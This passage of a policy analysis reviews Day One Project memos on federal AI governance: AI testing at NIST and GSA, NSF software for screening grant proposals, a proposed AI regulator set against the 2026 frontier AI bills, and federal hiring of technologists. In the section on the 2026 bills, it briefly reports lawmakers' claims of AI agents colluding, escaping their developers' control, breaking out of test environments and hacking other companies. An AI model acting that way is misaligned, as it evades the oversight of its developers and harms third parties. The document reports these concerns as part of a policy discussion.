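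In March 2026 it signed an agreement with GSA. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* (2026) describes the agreement as an effort to create consistent tests for AI before agencies rely on it. The work supports USAi, a GSA platform where agencies try out generative AI. GSA says CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. Executive Gov, a trade news site, adds that the two will produce guidelines for assessing AI before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

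The agreement resembles the testbed memo in involving the same two agencies, fitting tests to the use, and paying attention to systems after deployment. However, NIST describes CAISI's part as developing methods for GSA and its partner agencies, with no mention of a report card on each system. The platform is also for generative AI tools, not every model that helps decide who gets a benefit. GSA traces the agreement to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. The resemblance is weak evidence that anyone was following Huang, because NIST's work on measurement and GSA's role in purchasing make them obvious partners.

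USAi suggests that the agencies using a shared service could pay for it. Bordoloi (2026) reported for CDO Magazine that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. GSA has offered the service free, but agencies will have to reimburse it from fiscal 2027, according to its budget papers, quoted in GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. Charging lets the service grow with demand, but it also gives an agency short of money a reason to test less.

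NIST has started a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which some reports call a testbed. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it launched in July 2026 and grades models on data that NIST keeps exclusive. Withholding the data makes sense because a model that has seen the test questions in training will score too well. Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tests compare models on a subject, but an agency needs to know whether a particular product works on its own cases.

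CAISI's position has become less secure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which abbreviates the centre's name differently, reported that the company Scale released a benchmark for chemistry risks in October 2026 through a partnership with the centre. In early November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Huang had hoped that a testbed would increase public trust in the government's use of AI, which would be difficult for a centre that does not publish its research.

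President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. These provisions cannot be used to create a mandatory licence, and the order sets no purchasing rules. It gives NIST's director a consulting role but does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department declined to explain the omission to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

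The order thus addresses what a model could help an attacker do, while the testbed memo's concern was whether a model treats a benefits claimant properly. Both share the problem of outside scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* objects that the government has published no process that would let a developer predict the outcome of a review.

A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would add outside assessors from federally funded research centres, leaving the final decision to the NSA. The assessors would report whether a model exceeded each threshold, along with their methods and the model's limitations. Unlike Huang's proposal, this one includes a budget of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. These are rough planning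 figures for classified tests of a few very powerful models. A testbed for ordinary government systems would need less secrecy but would have to examine many more systems.

### Screening grant proposals

The grant-screening software that Harrus proposed for NSF would only remove the poor or incomplete proposals that reviewers reject immediately and unanimously. It would not judge scientific merit.

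Harrus's estimate of $300 million a year is the cost of all review at NSF, only part of which could be saved. At $6,000 per proposal, the middle of the estimated range, a filter that removed a fifth of NSF's 50,000 applications would save at most $60 million. The actual saving would probably be lower, because hopeless proposals take less time to read and part of the cost is salaries that NSF would go on paying.

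The pilot, a trial alongside ordinary review, also had an incomplete test of success. Harrus would have counted it a success if the software reliably identified proposals that people had ranked poorly, but NSF would also need to know how many good proposals the software had rejected. If it rejected 10,000 applications a year and one in a hundred deserved funding, 100 good projects would be turned down without anyone having read them.

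NSF does not appear to have run this pilot, although a year before the memo, Route Fifty's *Risk reduction for grants management* (2019) described an NSF tool that used machine learning to suggest reviewers. The closest item in NSF's inventory is a "resubmit checker", still in development in late 2025, which finds earlier proposals similar to a new one. That is a much easier task than recognising a bad idea, but staff could use the checker to return unrevised resubmissions, which Harrus had complained about.

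Pressure on staff has since pushed NSF further towards automation. In December 2025, after a 43-day government shutdown and large staff cuts, NSF (2025) issued a memorandum telling programme officers to make the most of automated tools, especially those that identify proposals to return without review. It also lowered the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two and encouraged officers to drop low-scoring proposals before panel discussion. People have already scored those proposals, so dropping them is not the machine triage that Harrus described. NSF attributes the changes to a staff survey and says that outside review will remain.

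Confidentiality limits which tools NSF can use. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* warns that the agency cannot protect the contents of a proposal once someone uploads them to an outside generative AI service. A filter running on NSF's own computers would avoid this problem.

A British funder's experience shows what can happen without a trial run. In September 2026 Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a publicly supported research network, had used AI to reject half the applications to a cybersecurity call before any person saw them. The network agreed to redo the process after academics protested, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Harrus had proposed removing only the clear failures, which are unlikely to make up half of all applications.

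Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested such software directly by having six freely available models score 2,267 British applications and comparing the results with the original reviewers' scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best model's correlation with an individual reviewer averaged 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Panel members agreed with each other more, at 0.38, and the model matched them less well, at 0.14. Yusuf concluded that such scores could not replace a panel but might help to pick out the weakest proposals early.

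The models were small and well behind the best of late 2026, so a current system may do better. The low agreement among reviewers is a more lasting problem, because it leaves no firm standard for checking the software. Harrus's focus on unanimous rejections partly avoids this, since the human verdict is clearest in those cases. The Day One Project has also published a different use for grant applications. In *Use Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Government Grant Data to Reveal Science Frontiers*, Ikeda and Thakur (2025) propose having AI read them to find promising areas of research, where a mistake would not deny an applicant a fair hearing.

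## Who was to oversee AI, and where would agencies find the experts?

Fleischmann and Greenberg wanted a new independent agency to oversee AI across the whole economy. Three bills in Congress in December 2026 would also create an AI regulator, but within the Commerce Department and mainly for the most powerful models. Either kind of regulator would need staff who understand the technology. One Day One memo on hiring became a federal programme, though the memo was not about AI.

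### A bureau for fair AI

Fleischmann and Greenberg, professors at the University of Texas at Austin, argued that technology companies were in effect making public policy whenever they chose what data to use or how to design an algorithm. The FAIRR Bureau they proposed would study the effects of AI and turn the findings into policy.

The research side would follow the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which Congress created in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. PCORI, a non-profit corporation with no power to regulate, funds studies that compare medical treatments. Congress barred Medicare from denying coverage solely because of PCORI's findings. The policy side would follow the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which also dates from 2010. The CFPB writes binding rules for lenders, examines large banks and sues companies. The Federal Reserve funds it, so it does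 not depend on Congress's annual budget.

Fleischmann and Greenberg do not say which of the CFPB's powers their agency would have, or what it would cost. Most of their plan is about research, public education and policy recommendations, which a body like PCORI could handle. They mention regulation in the agency's name and in the conclusion, but do not say whether the agency could inspect or fine companies.

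The Bureau would start with five subjects:

- **Work:** retraining, and bias in hiring.
- **National security:** elections, and drones and robots in combat.
- **Health:** vaccine misinformation, and fair clinical trials.
- **Justice:** facial recognition, and biased sentencing software.
- **Transport:** aviation safety and self-driving vehicles.

Other agencies already regulated parts of this list. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law on discrimination in hiring. Fleischmann and Greenberg discussed only NSF when they explained why an existing agency would be unsuitable. They said that NSF's research had no clear route into policy and that political pressure could affect what it funded. They said an independent agency that handled both research and policy would let each inform the other.

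That is a reasonable argument for connecting research to policy, but PCORI is an awkward precedent because Congress deliberately kept its research largely separate from coverage decisions. Independence is also harder to secure than the memo suggests. In June 2020, six months before the memo, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the CFPB's director at will. In February 2025 a new acting director told the CFPB's staff to stop nearly all their work.

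### Certifying a system as fair

Fleischmann and Greenberg suggested two levels of certification. A system would have to meet a minimum standard to win approval, and an especially ethical one could earn a label like the Energy Star on efficient appliances. For software that ranks job applicants, for example, the Bureau would first work out how it affected employers and different groups of applicants, and then set the standard accordingly.

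The memo leaves it to the Bureau to define fairness. Some delay is sensible, since fairness in hiring may differ from fairness in sentencing. But companies could not know what they had to achieve until the Bureau settled on a definition, and groups with opposing interests may never agree on one. The memo also assigns approval to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and radio equipment and has no authority over hiring software.

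The proposal is also in tension with Fleischmann and Greenberg's earlier statement that months or years of rigorous testing before release are not realistic. They feared that slow approval would cause the United States to lose its technological lead and annoy the public. The two positions are compatible if the minimum check is quick or applies only to high-stakes uses, but the memo doesn't set a time limit or a threshold.

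The memo's main example of AI's dangers was the flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The system was conventional software that did not learn from data. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A definition of AI broad enough to include it would cover much ordinary safety software. Because the FAA had certified the aircraft, the crashes are better evidence for stronger certification at an existing regulator than for a new regulator. The example does support the memo's separate point that people should know when an automated system can affect their safety, since pilots had not known that this system was on the aircraft.

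### The regulators proposed in 2026

Congress has considered assigning AI oversight to several departments. A Senate bill in the previous Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

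The debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described a marked shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the security risks. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its Democratic co-leader, Lori Trahan, has since revised it without a formal Republican partner.

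In early December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a second proposal, the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of a third, the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three, none of which is law.

| | FAIRR Bureau | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Independent agency | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
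| Subject | AI applications generally | Frontier models | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who evaluates | The Bureau's researchers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside companies |
| Control over release | Possible minimum standard | Power to block dangerous models | Approval required | Government standards and power to block |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined "frontier" models, the most capable ones, as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A typical program for ranking job applicants and the 737 MAX software would both fall far below that figure. Passing one of these bills would therefore leave most of the FAIRR Bureau's first five subjects with the agencies that already handle them.

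The harms people fear from AI have changed a great deal. Fleischmann and Greenberg worried about biased decisions, lost jobs, misinformation and unsafe machines. None of their priorities concerned an AI system escaping its developer's control. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited a summer of incidents involving AI agents and warned of catastrophic and possibly existential risks. Schiff made a similar case that month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) and pointed to researchers who had lost control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Distrust of self-regulation is common to both periods. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objected that companies write their own rules while their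 models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let NIST's testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Fleischmann and Greenberg had wanted policymakers to keep up with innovation, not to slow it down. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the present rate of progress, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

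Putting the regulator in Commerce gives it access to NIST's existing staff and methods, but also places it under a cabinet secretary who serves at the president's pleasure and whose department promotes American business. The FAIRR memo's proposal was meant to avoid that kind of political control. A new office in an existing department can also be weak in other ways. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the July bill for saying little about the office that would run the system.

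The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts rely on outside verifiers, which requires fewer government staff, but companies could favour lenient auditors if they could choose their own. To address this problem, a September 2026 FAS memo proposed a clearinghouse to accredit auditors and help assign them to audits.

The FAIRR memo came before all of these bills, but they have only the general idea of a federal AI regulator in common with it. No official or sponsor appears to have cited the memo.

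### American leadership abroad

The FAIRR Bureau would also have represented the United States at the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. Abecassis and colleagues devoted their whole memo to international work. They wanted the government to invest in the forums debating digital rules and to join like-minded countries in promoting a shared set of digital rights there. They thought the National Security Commission on AI and Trump's 2019 executive order had concentrated on security and competitiveness and had not seriously addressed international governance.

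Abecassis and colleagues were especially concerned about people outside the developed world. Companies offer the same algorithms in many countries, but the best-known debates about regulating them took place almost entirely in Washington and the capitals of other rich countries. They thought a more inclusive approach would help the United States persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules, and so prevent a "splinternet", an internet divided by conflicting national systems.

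The memo's two aims can conflict because governments that help write the rules may not want the ones Washington prefers. The summary predicts that they will "converge under U.S. leadership" but doesn't address what happens if they don't.

For a time, US policy moved in the direction the memo recommended. In March 2024 the United States led a UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI that also called for help for developing countries. That September it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which RPC's *AI Regulation Globally* (2026) describes as the main legally binding treaty on the subject. There is no documented link between these steps and the memo, and other governments and organisations were urging the same things. The Trump administration changed course, and in February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

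Countries have not converged on one approach. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) found that the African Union stresses control over its own data, to prevent "digital colonialism", while the EU relies on legal compliance and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations on voluntary standards. The school argues that different systems can still work together if their rules serve similar purposes. If so, Abecassis and colleagues were right to want developing countries involved but too worried about the lack of a common model.

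### The talent paper

The Day One Project's main paper on hiring, *Technical Talent Strategies to Build Capacity, Accelerate Priorities and Drive Change*, describes "hollowed out" agencies that lacked the staff and skills to carry out President Biden's programmes on climate, COVID-19 and the economy. It recommends that the White House update its assessments of skills gaps and fill more than 5,000 positions by the end of 2021.

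The web page is dated 25 October 2021, which would have left ten weeks. The text is probably older, because it calls for assessments "by the fall of 2021" and refers to the launch of a Digital Corps that GSA had already announced in August.

| Hiring route | How it works | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Corps | Two-year fellowships for technologists early in their careers | At least 50 fellows in the first half of fiscal 2022 |
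| Presidential Management Fellows | Agencies hire from a pool of finalists with advanced degrees | A larger pool with more technologists |
| Internships and graduate schemes | Agencies take on students and recent graduates, then make some permanent | 10–15% of agency positions |
| Schedule A(r) fellowships | Agencies appoint people for up to four years without the usual competitive examination | A scheme in every cabinet department |
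| Expert-led assessment | Specialists interview applicants, replacing simple questionnaires | About 1,000 permanent hires in 2021 |
| Agency digital teams | The US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, starts a team and the agency takes it over | A team in every cabinet department |
| Technology Modernization Fund | Money for computer upgrades also pays for the staff to carry them out | A staffing plan for each project |
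| Loans between agencies | Employees move temporarily to a priority project | None |
| Civic leave | Companies encourage employees to spend time in government | At least 25 companies by the end of 2021 |

The paper also suggests using a COVID-19 executive order to pilot hiring outside experts. Other proposals would make the hiring routes easier to use by holding White House officials responsible for shortages, running a recruitment campaign aimed at young people, and creating a network where personnel staff and lawyers share fast hiring methods.

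Expert-led assessment is probably the most useful idea for AI, because a personnel officer cannot easily tell from a questionnaire who can evaluate a model. But the targets for expert-led assessment and the Digital Corps add up to only about 1,050 hires, roughly a fifth of the 5,000. The rest would have to come through routes for which the paper gives no number of new hires. Several of those routes bring people in only temporarily, which suits a software project better than the permanent oversight posts proposed in the procurement memo.

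AI appears only once in the paper, in advice to prioritise good data leadership "especially in agencies pushing for AI and machine learning". Tech Talent Project, a non-profit founded by former White House technologists, had already used almost the same sentence in *Memos for a Tech Transition* (2020), which it prepared for both presidential campaigns. This one remark is not enough evidence to link the paper to any later AI hiring programme.

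### The Digital Corps

*The Digital Corps* (Sinai and Kuang, 2020), a Day One memo from December 2020, proposed two-year fellowships for recent graduates and other young technologists. Nick Sinai had been a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, and Chris Kuang had co-founded Coding it Forward, a non-profit that placed students in federal agencies. They reported that only about a fifth of federal IT staff were under 40. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, less than 1% of the 8,000 IT workers were under 30.

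Fellows would work in agencies with senior mentors, change placements at least once, and could then compete for permanent jobs. A small office at GSA or the government's personnel office would run the scheme. Each fellow would cost the host agency about $100,000 to $150,000 a year, including salary and overheads. The National Security Commission on AI had proposed an academy for digital staff, but it would take six or seven years to produce graduates. Sinai and Kuang said a first group of 20 to 50 fellows could start within 12 months.

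GSA launched the US Digital Corps on 30 August 2021. In June 2022 it chose 38 fellows from more than 1,000 applicants, according to GSA's *U.S. Digital Corps Marks First Year, Driving Impact in Federal Technology* (2022). The third group, in August 2024, had 70 fellows from more than 2,000 applications, and GSA assigned more than 40 of them to AI-related projects (GSA, 2024). Fewer than 4% of applicants got a place in either year, so the number of funded positions limited the programme more than lack of interest did.

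This is a rare case that meets all three criteria for influence. The memo came first, and the Corps matches it in name, length, host agency and initial size. FedScoop's *White House launches US Digital Corps* credited the Day One Project with the proposal. In the Belfer Center's *U.S. Digital Corps Expands Government Expertise* (2021), Sinai said he had developed it with Biden's policy committees, transition officials and the new administration, and had "also" published it through the Project. Kuang then joined the government to help launch the Corps. The memo was one part of a campaign by well-connected people, and the Corps might have existed without it.

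Sinai had hoped for salaries in the low six figures, but GSA could offer $80,000 in Washington. That was well above the $55,000 typical for federal graduate recruits, though less than leading technology companies paid.

### From the AI hiring drive to the Tech Force

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 began a government-wide drive to hire AI specialists through the Digital Corps and other programmes. By July 2024 the White House had counted more than 200 hires. These were useful to agencies with few AI specialists, but far fewer than the 5,000 technical vacancies that the talent paper had proposed filling in one year.

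The better hiring methods were still uncommon. In a later Day One memo, *Onboarding Critical Talent in Days*, Hartwig (2024) wrote that government-wide hiring and shared lists made up a small part of federal recruitment. A shared list lets an agency hire a qualified applicant whom another agency interviewed but did not choose, without a new application. Agencies also had trouble keeping staff. Of the science and technology staff who left large agencies between 2020 and 2024, 45% quit rather than retired.

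In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled several hiring routes that the talent paper had recommended. It revoked Executive Order 14110 on its first day and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. In February it ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, and in March GSA closed 18F, its team of software designers and engineers. The Digital Corps survived, and FedScoop's short profile *Chris Kuang* called it a key source of technical staff under Trump as well, but gave no numbers.

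The administration then started its own recruitment programme, the US Tech Force, which the personnel office announced on 15 December 2025. It would bring in engineers, data scientists and AI specialists for two years. TBPN Digest's *Scott Kupor launches US Techforce* (2025) gave the programme's target as 1,000 recruits, possibly growing to 5,000 or 10,000. Kupor, the head of the personnel office, was trying to solve the same problem as Sinai and Kuang: only 7% of federal employees were early in their careers, against an estimated 25–30% at leading technology companies. The first recruits were due to start in early 2026. No count of those in post has surfaced, so it is unclear how close the Tech Force came to 1,000 by the end of 2026.

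The Tech Force resembles the Digital Corps in length and in its focus on young technologists, but it also borrows experienced managers from companies, much as the talent paper's civic leave would have done. The Jackpot's *Trump’s Tech Force Treads Familiar Ground for Former Government Tech Leaders* names xAI, Meta and Microsoft among the partners. Such managers could bring skills that new graduates lack, but all three companies develop AI, and a manager who expects to return to one of them would be a poor choice to test that company's models or decide whether an agency should buy them.
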